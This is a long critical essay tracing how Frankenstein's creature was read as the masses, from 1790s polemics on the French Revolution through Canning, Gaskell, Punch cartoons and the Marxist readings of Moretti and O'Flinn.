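# Political readings of the Frankenstein myth: the monster as the masses

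## Monsters in the quarrel over the French Revolution, and the novel of 1818

*Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*, a novel by the English writer Mary Shelley (1797–1851), appeared anonymously in London in 1818. It tells of a student, Victor Frankenstein, who makes a living being out of parts of corpses and then deserts him. In political readings, the book is about rulers and the people they fear. Victor stands for those who govern society or try to remake it. The creature, who has no name in the novel, stands for the masses, meaning the common people seen as a single body, usually by someone afraid of them. Politicians and cartoonists used the story this way for much of the nineteenth century, and literary critics returned to the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. The imagery is older than the novel. In the 1790s, British writers argued over whether the French Revolution was a monster and,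 if so, who had bred it. Mary Shelley's parents, the philosopher William Godwin and the feminist writer Mary Wollstonecraft, were closely involved in that argument.

The novel opens in the Arctic, where an explorer named Robert Walton takes a dying man aboard his ship. The man, Victor, is the son of a prominent Geneva family, and he tells Walton his history. As a student at Ingolstadt in Bavaria, he gathered materials from charnel houses and dissecting rooms, built a gigantic man, brought him to life and ran from him in disgust. The creature, left alone, learned about fire by burning his hand. He hid beside the cottage of a poor family, the De Laceys, secretly cut their firewood, and learned to speak and read by eavesdropping on the lessons they gave a foreign guest. When he showed himself, they drove him off. He burned down the cottage, killed Victor's small brother William and planted evidence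 on a servant, Justine, whom the Genevan court hanged. Then he found Victor in the Alps, told him his story and asked for a mate, promising to take her away to the wilds of South America. Victor agreed and began to build her, but then tore her to pieces. In return, the creature killed Victor's friend Clerval and, on the wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor has been chasing him north ever since. With the ship caught in the ice, Walton's sailors make him promise to turn back if they get free, to Victor's disgust. Victor dies, and the creature comes aboard, mourns over him and leaves to burn himself to death.

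### The monsters of the 1790s

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) gave the conservative side most of its vocabulary. Burke, a member of Parliament, had sympathised with the American colonists, so his hostility to the French surprised many readers. His most quoted monster is an army whose soldiers govern themselves, a political monster that has "always ended by devouring those who have produced it". Critics usually credit the words to Burke, as Marilyn Butler did in the London Review of Books in 1988, but he was quoting a speech that the French war minister, La Tour du Pin, made to the National Assembly on 4 June 1790. Whole regiments had mutinied, and garrison commanders had died with their throats cut in front of their own men. The minister argued that an army must never be more than an instrument. Once it starts to deliberate and to act on its own resolutions,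 he said, the state becomes a "military democracy", whatever it calls itself.

Burke thought this true and wise, and he blamed the Assembly for creating the monster. La Tour du Pin could not understand what had come over soldiers he had lived among for fifty years. Burke replied that the Assembly understood it well, because its members had preached equality, abolished titles and left the murder of governors unpunished, and armed men had drawn the obvious lesson. He predicted that some popular general would win the troops over and become master of the Assembly and of the whole republic. In this passage the makers are legislators, and their monster is the army, a tool that has begun to make decisions. Burke's later monsters are more lurid. In 1796 he described a "hideous phantom" rising from the tomb of the murdered French monarchy, and accused the revolutionaries of stripping lead from coffins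 to make bullets.

Mary Shelley probably took the monster's birthplace from the Abbé Augustin Barruel, a French priest in exile in London. His *Memoirs Illustrating the History of Jacobinism* blamed the Revolution on a conspiracy, and the reference article *Barruel, Augustin* ranks the work among the most widely read of its day. Barruel traced the plot to the Illuminati, a secret society whose founder, Adam Weishaupt, taught law at Ingolstadt. *Code of the Illuminati*, the third part of the work, describes a chain of command in which each adept drills two others, so that one man can set thousands in motion. It ends with a promise to show how the society's code "engendered that disastrous monster called Jacobin". The Jacobins were the radical party of the Revolution, and in Britain their name became an insult for anyone who seemed to share their aims. Mary and Percy Shelley read Barruel together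 on their tour of the Continent in 1814, and two years later she sent Victor to study at Ingolstadt. But the creature's revolt against its maker must have another source, because Barruel's monster never turns on anyone who made it. Elsewhere in the *Memoirs* he calls the Revolution a true child of its parent sect and its crimes a "filial duty".

In George Walker's satirical novel *The Vagabond* (1799, according to its modern publisher), Doctor Alogos, a comfortable disciple of the new philosophy, lectures in a barn he calls the Hall of Science. He abuses the recent peace with America and announces that mankind was born for rebellion. Some soldiers on their way home take this as an insult, a one-legged sailor throws a cudgel at his head, and soon one of the philosophers is crying that "this many-headed monster will devour us". The critic Lee Sterrenburg, who dated the novel to 1798 and compared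 it with *Frankenstein* in a 1979 essay, called this a standard conservative device in which the utopian reformer breeds the monster that threatens him. He mistook the speaker for Stupeo, the book's chief radical, and the scene fits his description less well than he suggested. It does show a reformer facing a crowd he cannot control, but the men who start the trouble are patriots he has offended, and their anger owes nothing to his teaching.

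Conservatives also called individuals monsters. Horace Walpole called Godwin one of the greatest monsters in history. In 1800, when Godwin and Wollstonecraft's daughter, the future Mary Shelley, was three, the *Anti-Jacobin Review* described the couple's followers as "the spawn of the monster".

Wollstonecraft had already answered Burke in *An Historical and Moral View* of the Revolution (1794), much of which she wrote in France during the Terror. She set out to explain the violence without excusing it. She described the women of Paris parading the heads of two hated officials on pikes, and called the women monsters. She asked how a people came to have "bred up" such creatures, and answered that the despotism of ages had depraved the lower orders. As long as despotism and superstition lasted, she argued, every upheaval would bring out the vices they had engendered, "to devour their parents".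 Burke had used the same image of the devouring child in the *Reflections*, but Wollstonecraft made the old regime the parent.

Both camps used the image of the monster but disagreed about who had created it. In the conservative reading, reckless reformers create a monster they cannot control, because ideas pass from educated men to the crowd, which turns them into violence. Radicals blamed the rulers, whose neglect and oppression turned the oppressed into monsters. Both readings fit *Frankenstein* with very little adjustment, because Victor is both a reckless experimenter and a parent who abandons his creation.

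### Burke's body and a philosopher's voice

Sterrenburg tries to explain what Mary Shelley did with this inheritance. He first reads Victor as a parody of her father, William Godwin. In *Political Justice* (1793), Godwin looked forward to a time when people would stop having children and perhaps stop dying, leaving "a race of men, and not of children". Victor also means to found a race without a woman's help, but he wants its gratitude and imagines the new species blessing him as its source. His trips to the graveyard also have a precedent in anti-radical fiction. In Walker's novel *The Vagabond*, Stupeo digs up bodies for a surgeon and is untroubled because he believes a rotting corpse and a bank of violets are the same matter in different forms. Victor says that a churchyard was to him merely "the receptacle of bodies deprived of life". The likeness is striking, but it does not prove that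 Mary Shelley had read Walker's novel.

Mary Shelley could also find fault with Victor without turning against her father, William Godwin. In *The Monster Speaks*, a chapter of his history of the Frankenstein story, Chris Baldick (1987) points to Godwin's novel *St. Leon* (1799). Its hero discovers the elixir of life, tries to benefit mankind and brings about the deaths of the people he loves. He concludes that such secrets cut a man off from "the dearest ties of human existence". Nearly the same thing happens to Victor. If his ruin is read as a warning against solitary benefactors, that warning may reflect Godwin's later doubts rather than Burke's views.

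In the more original part of his essay, Sterrenburg argues that the creature's body comes from Burke: he has risen from the grave, he is hideous, and everyone who sees him runs. But he speaks much like a radical philosopher of the 1790s, reasoning about causes and blaming society for his crimes. Victor, who has the philosopher's part in the plot, screams about fiends and the tortures of hell. For Baldick, Mary Shelley's most important subversion of the idea of a monster is letting the creature talk. Monsters had traditionally been things to look at, displayed as moral lessons about vice. In the novel, only old De Lacey, who is blind, gives the creature a fair hearing.

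Sterrenburg then made a larger claim, that Mary Shelley turned politics into psychology. The story takes place in the 1790s but leaves out the Revolution. Walker's grave-robber works in the name of philosophy, whereas Victor works alone, in a locked room, for reasons he barely understands. Burke and Wollstonecraft had written about crowds, the most terrible of them made up of women. Mary Shelley replaced these crowds with one male who attacks one family. Her three narrators disagree about why it all went wrong. Godwin and Burke each believed they knew where evil came from. In Sterrenburg's view, Mary Shelley was not sure, and her book undermines every ideology it borrows from.

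The best test of this is the passage in which the creature learns about property. He listens at the cottage while Felix De Lacey teaches his guest from *Ruins*, the French radical Volney's reflections on the fall of empires. He hears of "the division of property, of immense wealth and squalid poverty". He learns that men respect birth and riches, and that someone with neither counts as a vagabond and a slave who must spend his strength "for the profit of the chosen few". He then applies the lesson to himself, recognizing that he has "no money, no friends, no kind of property".

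The scene strongly supports Sterrenburg's point about the voice. It gives less support to his point about psychology, since an analysis of who works and who profits is not about the inner life. The scene is so contrived that, as Baldick sensibly infers, Mary Shelley must have wanted the lecture on inequality in it. He also notes a literary model, a sketch by Madame de Genlis that she read in the summer of 1816, in which Pygmalion's statue comes to life and is horrified to learn of slavery and poverty. The innocent who sees society fresh was therefore a stock device. This explains the form of the scene but does not make its content any less political.

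Besides lacking property, the creature says that he is deformed, that he is not even "of the same nature as man", and that he has seen nobody like himself, whereas a poor man has other poor men. The De Laceys live on a rented plot and Felix's earnings as a labourer, yet when they see the creature they behave just as the rich do. Anyone who reads him as the masses has to explain why the poor throw him out. Sterrenburg's answer was that in the 1790s the creature would have found plenty of other rebellious monsters in print, but by 1818 they had gone. This is ingenious, but the simpler explanation is that Mary Shelley gave him two separate grievances, his poverty and his appearance, and only the first is political.

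"I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," the creature tells Victor in the Alps, summing up the radical reading. But he is a murderer who wants something from Victor, and most of the evidence for his early goodness comes from his own account. Victor does confirm the essential part, against his own interest, when he admits that on the first night the creature stood by his bed with one hand stretched out, and that Victor fled. Baldick takes the gesture for a greeting. The creature's demands are not very revolutionary. He calls Victor his "natural lord and king" and offers to obey him if Victor does a master's duty and cares for him.

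Justine's death is awkward for every version of the argument. If the creature speaks for the oppressed, it is odd that he sends a servant girl to the gallows. Baldick reads the frame-up as the creature's way of making respectable Geneva condemn an innocent person, as it would condemn him on sight. A priest even bullies her into a false confession. Elizabeth takes the lesson and says that men now appear to her "as monsters thirsting for each other's blood". A court, a church and a wrongful hanging are public matters, and they make it difficult to accept that Mary Shelley had left politics behind. Sterrenburg's thesis fits the chapters about Victor's dreams and terrors much better than it fits the creature's story or the trial.

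### The first readers

The 1818 edition was anonymous but dedicated to William Godwin, and reviewers judged it by that dedication. The Tory *Quarterly Review* called the book "a tissue of horrible and disgusting absurdity" and complained that it taught no lesson of conduct or morality. The *Edinburgh Magazine* thought it came even closer to impiety than Godwin's own novels. Its reviewer wondered whether the author meant to show that human powers have been "wisely limited", but Baldick observes that this was only a guess, and that hardly anyone at first read the story as a warning against presumption. Sir Walter Scott, in *Blackwood's*, was kinder and admired the author's imagination. A writer in *Knight's Quarterly Magazine*, reviewing the second edition in 1824, sided entirely with the monster, writing that "the justice is indisputably on his side".

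Butler, in the London Review of Books, concluded that the reviewers broadly agreed to treat the struggle between creature and creator as a political allegory. That goes further than the reviews quoted by Baldick support. Those reviewers judge the book by the politics of the man it honours, and object to its irreligion or applaud its sense of justice, but none identifies the creature with the people.

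Percy Shelley came closest to a general statement in a review of his wife's novel, which he wrote as if he were an impartial stranger. He praised the novel for tracing the creature's crimes to definite causes rather than to some unaccountable wickedness, and gave its moral as "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." This is Wollstonecraft's argument about the Paris crowd, applied to one man. The review was not published until 1832. By then Mary Shelley had revised the novel in a more cautionary spirit, and theatre audiences had been watching a mute version of the creature for nine years.

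## How the monster came to stand for slaves and workers, 1823 to the 1880s

The mute creature first appeared on stage on 28 July 1823, in Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* at the English Opera House in London. He was light blue from head to foot, and he entered by smashing through a laboratory door and leaping down onto the stage. Peake had written him no lines, so the actor T. P. Cooke played him entirely in mime. The playbill had a blank where his name would have been. The play was performed thirty-seven times that season, and Baldick credits it with setting the pattern for nearly every later stage version and for the 1931 film.

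Peake also made the story's religious moral explicit. In the novel, Victor runs from his creature with no thought of having offended God, but in the play he announces that a flash has broken in on his soul "and tells me my attempt was impious". His servant Fritz, a countryman, has already guessed that "my master is raising the Devil", like Dr Faustus. When protesters put up placards urging fathers of families to stay away, the management defended the play by advertising its "striking moral", the fatal result of prying too far into nature.

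The stage directions make the silenced creature more sympathetic than he is in Baldick's account, where he is only a rampaging embodiment of Victor's impiety. At their first meeting he approaches his maker with "gestures of conciliation", but Frankenstein reaches for a sword. Later he carries the unconscious Agatha De Lacey to her blind father and guides the old man's hand to support her, just before her brother walks in with a loaded gun. The reviewer for the *Times* disliked these gentle moments because he wanted the creature to be simply an instrument of punishment. Audiences could still pity the creature, but they could no longer hear him argue his case. He never learns about property or tells Frankenstein what a maker owes to the thing he has made.

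The *Examiner*'s critic wrote that he was half inclined to take the play as a satire on "our Irish system", which makes monsters and then shoots them "for being precisely what they have been made". He pointed out that the creature had been willing to cut wood and carry loads until people drove him off. The critic was partly joking, but unlike the reviewers of 1818, he compared the creature to a real people under a real government.

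### Canning's giant child

Less than eight months after the play opened, the Foreign Secretary, George Canning, used the story in a House of Commons debate on slavery in the West Indies, on 16 March 1824. Parliament had resolved the year before to improve the slaves' condition and prepare them for eventual freedom. Since then, thousands of slaves in the colony of Demerara had rebelled, and the authorities had put down the revolt with great bloodshed. Canning's speech, as Hansard reports it, set out new rules for Trinidad. They ended the flogging of women and the use of the whip to drive men in the fields, stopped owners from splitting families at sales, and allowed slaves to save money and buy their freedom. Canning refused to go faster, and said that if he had to choose between permanent slavery and immediate abolition, he might leave things as they were.

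He then described the slave as having a man's strength and "the intellect only of a child". He said that turning the slave loose would repeat the experiment in "a recent romance", whose hero builds a giant, cannot give it "a perception of right and wrong", and "recoils from the monster which he has made".

Canning's description closely fits the creature in Peake's play, but not Mary Shelley's, who reads *Paradise Lost*, reasons about justice and knows exactly what he has done wrong. In the play, Frankenstein laments that he has made a creature of gigantic strength "but with the mind of an infant", which is almost Canning's phrase. Canning spoke of a romance, so he meant the book, but the play or talk about it had probably influenced his idea of what the book contained.

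In Canning's comparison, Parliament makes the monster by freeing the slave. A radical would have said that slavery had made it long before, and Canning's own speech supported that argument, since he had just told the House that the whip put the slave "on a footing with the cattle of the field". No one in the debate was asking for what he warned against. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton had interrupted to say that he wanted to free only the slaves' children, and Canning thanked him for disclaiming anything more, but still went on to compare the freed slave to the monster.

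Mary Shelley was flattered by the mention. Baldick remarks that she seems not to have noticed that Canning was using her story to put off reform and portray the slave as a mindless brute. Canning had written against the Jacobins as a young man and had helped to found the *Quarterly Review*, which condemned the novel in 1818. His use of the monster follows the conservative reading, with liberators replacing Burke's reckless philosophers. Parliament did not pass an act to abolish colonial slavery until 1833.

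### The missing soul

In November 1830 *Fraser's Magazine*, a Tory monthly, compared a state without religion to "the Frankenstein monster, without a pure and vivifying principle". The writer explained that the limbs of such a body are of different natures and that the compound is corrupt and disgusting. The monster here stands for a whole commonwealth rather than a particular class. In the novel, Victor cannot say why the creature is ugly when he chose beautiful parts for it, and the question is left open. The comparison in *Fraser's*, which Baldick quotes, offered a religious answer, that such a body lacks a soul.

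In the third edition, published in 1831, Victor speaks for the first time of having given his creature "the mockery of a soul". He twice calls his work unhallowed, and he describes the creature as "the living monument of presumption and rash ignorance". The word "presumption" was also new, and it was the title of Peake's play, which Mary Shelley had seen in 1823 and thought managed the story badly. A Romantic Circles note on *the living monument of presumption* regards this as perhaps the only place in the novel where readers can sense her responding to how others had received it. *It lives!*, an article on the stage versions, suggests more broadly that they may have prompted her revisions. The shared title is good evidence that the play influenced her choice of "presumption", but weaker evidence that it influenced the other changes, because religious vocabulary was widespread by 1830. Butler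 noted in the London Review of Books that Scott and Godwin were also giving their old novels a more spiritual and timeless gloss for the new cheap reprints.

Other changes affected the politics directly. In the 1818 edition, Elizabeth protests before Justine's execution against the idea of retribution, of punishing one killing with another. Mary Shelley cut that speech and gave Justine a new one, advising Elizabeth "to submit in patience to the will of Heaven". She also made Walton more reckless. He now declares that one man's life would be a small loss compared with the knowledge he wants, and Victor tells his story so that Walton can draw "an apt moral" from it. In 1818 Victor only thought the story might interest him.

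The passages Mary Shelley left alone in 1831 matter as much as the ones she changed. The revised text keeps the creature's lesson on wealth and poverty and Elizabeth's remark about men as monsters. Victor is more pious, but the creature's complaint against him is the same. Butler concluded that Mary Shelley, even with the theatre's help, failed to take the politics out of *Frankenstein* for her own time, because the monster's old meaning as an outbreak of popular energy was too deeply rooted or still too useful. A simpler reason is that the speeches survived, so the radical reading remained available, at least to people who read the book.

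### "Why have we made them what they are?"

By the late 1830s, prosperous Britons feared factory workers more than any other group. Thomas Carlyle drew heavily on the old language of monstrosity in his history of the French Revolution (1837), then turned to the British poor in *Chartism* (1839), named after the mass movement demanding the vote for working men. Boots-Marshall (2005), in *Rhetorical Transformations*, quotes his monstrous image of the labouring classes' wretchedness, which "welters, huge, dark, and baleful", like something in Dante's hell.

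Elizabeth Gaskell, a minister's wife in Manchester, had read Carlyle. Her first novel, *Mary Barton* (1848), centres on John Barton, a Chartist mill worker whose small son died because Barton was out of work and could not buy the food the boy needed. Barton goes to London with the Chartists' petition, Parliament refuses to hear it, and he comes home to hunger and opium. During the strike that follows, the workers' ragged, starving delegates meet the masters, and a young mill-owner named Harry Carson draws a caricature of them to amuse his friends. The men find the drawing and tear it into lots to decide who will kill him, and Barton draws the marked piece. The novel ends with Barton confessing to the murder to Carson's father, who turns to the Bible, forgives him and holds him as he dies.

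The Frankenstein passage comes in chapter 15 of the Project Gutenberg text of the novel, before the murder, when Barton can think only about why rich and poor are so separate if God made them both. Gaskell's narrator says that he had no education to give him wisdom, and adds, "The actions of the uneducated seem to me typified in those of Frankenstein". Gaskell has given the maker's name to the monster, a mistake that was already becoming common, and there is no reason to think she meant anything by it. But it leaves her comparison without a maker, so she has to supply one later in the paragraph.

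Her monster has "many human qualities" but is "ungifted with a soul", which she defines as "a knowledge of the difference between good and evil". Canning's monster lacked nearly the same thing, a "perception of right and wrong", but she adds the religious word "soul", from *Fraser's* and the 1831 text. Her description is wrong about the novel, where the creature's knowledge of good and evil torments him.

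In the next sentence Gaskell moves from Barton to the whole class, writing, "The people rise up to life". "Rise up" can mean both waking and rebelling. She continues, "they irritate us, they terrify us, and we become their enemies". The "we" are Gaskell and her comfortable readers, who have taken Victor's place. They start the quarrel, since the people have so far only come to life. Victor likewise flees from the bedside before the creature has harmed anyone.

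Gaskell then imagines the rulers winning. In the "sorrowful moment of our triumphant power", the people's eyes rest on them "with a mute reproach". Her monster can only look at its maker, as Cooke's did on stage at the English Opera House, whereas Mary Shelley's creature reproaches Victor eloquently for several chapters. Whether or not Gaskell had seen the play, her monster is much closer to Peake's than to the novel's.

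"Why have we made them what they are", Gaskell asks, "a powerful monster, yet without the inner means for peace and happiness?" Wollstonecraft had asked the same question about the women of Paris, and Gaskell repeats it in the next chapter. When one of the masters calls the strikers more like wild beasts than human beings, the narrator adds in brackets, "Well! who might have made them different?" The passage combines the conservative description of the monster, as strong and without moral sense, with the radical account of who is to blame, though the two arguments had been opposed since the 1790s.

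Gaskell contradicts the simile in the next few lines. She has said that the people have no soul and no voice, but she gives both to Barton, the one worker she describes at length. The narrator says that he became a Chartist and a Communist, all that people call visionary, but that being visionary "shows a soul". She credits him with a "rough Lancashire eloquence" that stirs other men, a fairly clear head for organising, and no selfish motives. The strikers, too, choose their delegates for their brains and "power of speech".

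Gaskell also limits her blame of the masters. Their great fault in the strike is that they do not explain themselves. They are cutting wages to beat foreign competitors, and she thinks the men might have accepted this if the masters had appealed to them as reasonable people. In her preface she declined to judge whether the workers' complaints of neglect were well founded, and she regretted that their belief in them had turned what might have been resignation to God's will into revenge. Justine gives similar advice in the 1831 *Frankenstein*. The critic Raymond Williams, whom Boots-Marshall quotes, thought Gaskell's fear had overcome her sympathy. He read Harry Carson's murder as an expression of the middle-class dread of violence, not as anything she had observed. Gaskell had probably heard of a real case, the shooting of a mill-owner's son named Thomas Ashton near Manchester in 1831, but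 such killings were rare, and Williams is right that a murderer is an odd choice to represent the Chartists. His objection applies less to the Frankenstein passage, because the fear is part of what she describes there, where "we" take fright and become enemies.

### The sorcerer and the gravediggers

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in London in February 1848, about eight months before *Mary Barton* appeared. The *Manifesto* begins with a spectre haunting Europe. Butler quotes Conor Cruise O'Brien's remark that this spectre "walks for the first time in the pages of Burke". Two later images are closer to the Frankenstein story, and readers easily confuse them.

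The Communist Manifesto, in the standard English translation of 1888, compares modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer "no longer able to control the powers of the nether world" that he has called up. These powers are the means of production and exchange, meaning factories and trade, not the workers. They throw society into crises in which people go hungry because too much has been made. The likely source of the image is Goethe's ballad about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. Goethe's old master returns and restores order, but Marx and Engels have the master himself lose control, so nobody is left to stop the powers he called up.

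The workers appear a few paragraphs later. The bourgeoisie has forged the weapons that will kill it and has also brought into being the men who will use them, the proletariat, Marx's term for the class that owns no property and lives by selling its labour. The chapter ends with the claim that the bourgeoisie produces, above all, "its own grave-diggers". Here too a creation destroys its maker, but the image is of ordinary men whose job is to bury the dead, not of a monster.

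Neither the *Manifesto* nor the first volume of *Capital* (1867) mentions Frankenstein. Marx's favourite monster in *Capital* is the vampire, which represents capital. Later critics have drawn the connection with Mary Shelley because the plots are similar.

Gaskell and the *Manifesto* agree that the employers had made the workers what they were. Gaskell thought this was a failure of care that better masters could have avoided, so she asks why it happened. The *Manifesto* treats it as a result of the masters' success, since they cannot expand industry without crowding workers together, and crowded workers organise. Gaskell's narrator says of the trade unions that "combination is an awful power", compares it to steam and warns that it needs "a high and intelligent will" to direct it. Marx and Engels welcomed the same development as the force that would dig the employers' grave.

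### The Frankensteins of *Punch*

The comic weekly *Punch* took up the monster in "The Irish Frankenstein", a cartoon of 4 November 1843 usually credited to Kenny Meadows. It was aimed at Daniel O'Connell's campaign to repeal the union of Ireland with Britain. O'Connell's rallies had drawn such large crowds that newspapers called them monster meetings, and the government had banned one that October. According to Butler, the monster appears alone in the cartoon. She thought that drawings like this helped to persuade Gaskell and much of the public that Frankenstein was the monster's name.

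John Tenniel, better known for illustrating *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, drew "The Brummagem Frankenstein" for the 8 September 1866 issue of *Punch*. Brummagem is an old name for Birmingham, and also slang for cheap, showy goods. The cartoon mocked John Bright, the city's Radical MP, who was touring the country to demand votes for working men. A gigantic labourer looms over Bright, who stammers that he has no fear of manhood suffrage. The joke is a short version of Burke's argument, but its warning proved wrong. The following year Parliament gave the vote to a large share of urban working men, and they did not turn on Bright or anyone else.

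Tenniel used the title "The Irish Frankenstein" again on 20 May 1882. Two weeks earlier, a secret society called the Invincibles had stabbed to death the new Chief Secretary for Ireland and his under-secretary in Phoenix Park, Dublin. The cartoon's Frankenstein is Charles Stewart Parnell, the leader of the Irish party at Westminster, who cowers before a masked giant with a bloody knife. In the caption, a mock extract from Parnell's works, he confesses that he breathed his own spirit into the giant. The real Parnell had condemned the murders at once and offered to resign.

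Butler describes the *Punch* monster as a gigantic ragged proletarian, usually shown with a middle-class friend. That description fits Bright's labourer well but the 1882 drawing poorly, because Parnell was a landowner and his monster stands for Irish political violence. In both of Tenniel's cartoons, the maker is a politician who has encouraged the discontented, and only he speaks. Neither cartoon blames Gaskell's "we". Nobody in the 1882 cartoon represents the British government, which the *Examiner*'s critic had blamed for making the Irish monster after seeing Frankenstein's creature on stage in 1823.

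## Moretti and O'Flinn read the creature as the working class, 1982–1983

In *The Dialectic of Fear*, the Italian critic Franco Moretti (1982) read the monster's maker as capital, a century after the last of the *Punch* cartoons that had made him a politician. He argued that Victor is tied to his creature as Marx thought capital was tied to labour, because capitalists fear the workers but cannot do without them. The following year, Paul O'Flinn, in *Productions and Reproductions*, read the novel as the story of a class that destroys its makers. Both critics took the creature to stand for the working class, but Moretti thought Mary Shelley wanted him to disappear, while O'Flinn thought she was torn.

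### Moretti's argument

Moretti begins with horror fiction in general, which he thinks comes from a society splitting into owners and workers, and from a wish to heal the split. In his account, the writer turns a conflict inside society into a monster outside it, so anyone who fights the monster, however stupid or self-satisfied, represents the whole human species. Because the conflict is disguised, readers "do not have to face up to what really frightens them", a phrase Jack Halberstam quotes in *Making Monsters* from the essay's closing pages. Moretti pairs the creature with the Count in Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (1897), who stands for capital, as the vampire does in Marx. The Count keeps no servants, takes no pleasure in blood and never wastes a drop, but he has to keep expanding.

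Moretti compares the creature to the proletariat, first because he has no name. He is called Frankenstein's monster, as a man might be called a Ford worker, because he belongs wholly to his maker. He is also "a collective and artificial creature", built out of many bodies. Moretti says the limbs came from the poor, whom the collapse of feudal society had driven into crime and early death. Modern science, which he reads as a metaphor for the factory, sewed them together and gave them a future. Shelley never says whose bodies Victor used, but Moretti's guess is fair, since anatomists of the time relied on the gallows and on grave-robbers, and the graves of the poor were the easiest to rob.

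Victor hates his work but cannot stop doing it, and he is horrified when the creature opens its eyes. Moretti sees in this the fear of having produced one's own gravediggers, as in the *Communist Manifesto*. He also explains the creature's ugliness politically. Victor says he chose beautiful features, but Moretti accuses him of lying and argues that he wanted a being whose inferiority anyone could see, at a time when clothes no longer marked rank because anybody with money could buy them.

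Moretti adds that the first factories disfigured their workers. Russell Smith (2019) cites an 1833 study that described bone deformities and stunted growth among factory children, which gives Moretti some support, although the study came fifteen years after the novel. But the creature is eight feet tall, and stronger and faster than any man, so he is a poor match for workers whose growth was stunted.

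Moretti calls the creature's demands "reformist". The creature asks for a place among human beings and, when he cannot have one, for a single companion as ugly as himself. These demands could hardly terrify anyone, so Moretti traces the terror to the scene where Victor imagines the pair having children, "a race of devils" who might threaten the existence of mankind. In Moretti's reading, Victor fears that the workers will multiply.

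This step in Moretti's argument has the most support in the period. In Rome, a *proletarius* was a citizen with nothing to offer the state except his children. In 1798 Thomas Malthus made the breeding of the poor a political question, in an essay written partly against Mary Shelley's father. Moretti thinks the phrase "race of devils" is one of the most reactionary things in the book, because it turns a class, which history has produced, into a race, which people can hate by instinct. He treats this as Mary Shelley's own view, but in the novel the words are Victor's, as he talks himself out of a promise.

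Moretti ends his argument with Walton, the explorer whose letters contain Victor's story, which in turn contains the creature's. Victor and the creature die without heirs, and Walton goes home to his family. Moretti argues that this arrangement reduces the struggle between Victor and the creature to something a traveller once heard about on a voyage. In his reading, Mary Shelley was trying to convince her readers that capitalism had no future and was "a bad dream, but a dream nonetheless".

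### O'Flinn and the sailors

O'Flinn starts by observing that the novel had no obvious reason to outlast its first printing. It was a teenager's first attempt at Gothic fiction, which two other novels of 1818, Jane Austen's *Northanger Abbey* and Thomas Love Peacock's *Nightmare Abbey*, made fun of. He reads the plot as a forecast that the new class the bourgeoisie has created and then "rejected and frustrated" will finally turn on its makers and destroy them, just as the creature drives Victor to his death. Edith Gardner quotes this passage in *Revolutionary Readings* and credits O'Flinn as the first scholar to do more than mention the British working class of the time as a subject of the novel. He connected the book with the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, because he saw the same cycle of murders and reprisals in both.

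O'Flinn called *Frankenstein* "a straightforward allegory of the class struggle", according to Baldick, who disagrees. But Baldick also credits him with describing Mary Shelley's attitude as an anxious liberalism, a mixture of fear and cautious sympathy. The second description is better and hard to reconcile with the first, since an author so divided is unlikely to have written a straightforward allegory.

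O'Flinn's best observation is about Walton's crew, hired men recruited from whaling ships who threaten to mutiny unless Walton promises to turn back. They are actual wage workers, acting together against an employer who is risking their lives. Baldick takes up the point and calls what they do "collective strike action". Moretti also mentions the sailors, but only as frightened men whose protests Walton accepts. Moretti thinks Victor's story has put Walton off his ambitions and that this change of heart saves him.

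The novel supports O'Flinn. When the sailors come to the cabin, the dying Victor urges them to go on, so his influence is still pushing Walton north. Walton gives in two days later, but he complains bitterly of cowardice and says he is coming back "ignorant and disappointed", words that Moretti himself quotes. He goes home because his crew will not follow him, not because he has been cured of anything. This damages the last step of Moretti's argument. The frame story can hardly be Mary Shelley's way of making workers disappear if the voyage ends safely only because workers refuse an order.

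The sailors are also a problem for O'Flinn's reading. They win their one demand without hurting anyone because there are several of them, whereas the creature's main complaint is that he is alone. Mary Shelley could evidently write about wage workers directly, so it is less obvious that she needed the creature to represent them.

Routledge later reprinted O'Flinn's essay in a reader on horror film, where it is useful because a new version can change what the monster means. James Whale's 1931 film gives the monster an abnormal brain, which Baldick describes as a way of evading the puzzle of his ugliness. The brain also provides a cause for his violence unrelated to neglect. The film still shows the assistant Fritz tormenting him with a torch, so the older explanation remains alongside the new one. But a viewer who thinks the brain was faulty from the start need not ask what society did to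 him.

### A worker with no work

The most serious difficulty for both critics is that Victor never puts the creature to work. As Baldick says, Victor does not build the creature as a machine, a robot, a slave or any other means of saving labour. He wants to be the father of a grateful new race. He also has little else in common with a capitalist. Butler, in the London Review of Books, points out that he is the eldest son of a Syndic, one of Geneva's chief magistrates, and was born into a governing elite.

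Moretti acknowledged that Victor cannot profit from the creature, because the novel contains no factories. He argued that Mary Shelley left them out because she valued the family above production and understood that factories would multiply the "race of devils" without limit. To remove the workers, she therefore had to remove capital as well. This is clever, but it means that nothing in the novel could count against his reading, since he can treat either the presence or the absence of factories as support. An omission is significant only when readers would expect to find what was left out, and they would not expect a factory in a story set in places like Geneva, a Bavarian university and the Arctic.

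The creature does work in one episode, for the De Laceys. At night he takes Felix's tools and cuts enough firewood to last the family several days, which leaves Felix free to mend the cottage and dig the garden. The family benefits from a labourer it does not see or pay, then drives him away when he reveals himself. This looks more like exploitation than anything Victor does, although the De Laceys are poor and do not know they are doing it.

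Red Wedge's *Chimeras of boundless grandeur*, a later essay that draws on Moretti, adjusts the theory by making the creature a proletarian whom capital has shut out of production. This is much closer to the novel, where nobody wants the creature's enormous strength. But it loses the centre of Moretti's argument. Moretti's capitalist is afraid because he depends on the workers and can never be free of them, whereas Victor doesn't depend on the creature for anything.

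Moretti's quotations also have problems. To show how inhuman Walton's idea of progress is, he quotes the remark that "One man's life or death were but a small price to pay" for knowledge. But Baldick shows that this is one of the lines Mary Shelley added in 1831. Moretti was describing the novel as a product of the early industrial revolution, yet part of his evidence for its cautionary frame dates from fifteen years after she began it.

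Moretti also quotes what he calls Frankenstein's last words, in which Victor praises the man who is content with his native town and then tells Walton to avoid ambition. The quotation joins a speech from early in Victor's story to a later one, which Moretti cuts off just before Victor changes his mind. "Yet why do I say this?" Victor asks, and he adds that "another may succeed" where he has failed. Baldick quotes these lines and suspects that the hesitation is Mary Shelley's own. The omitted lines make it hard to agree with Moretti that Victor ends up converted to the values of home.

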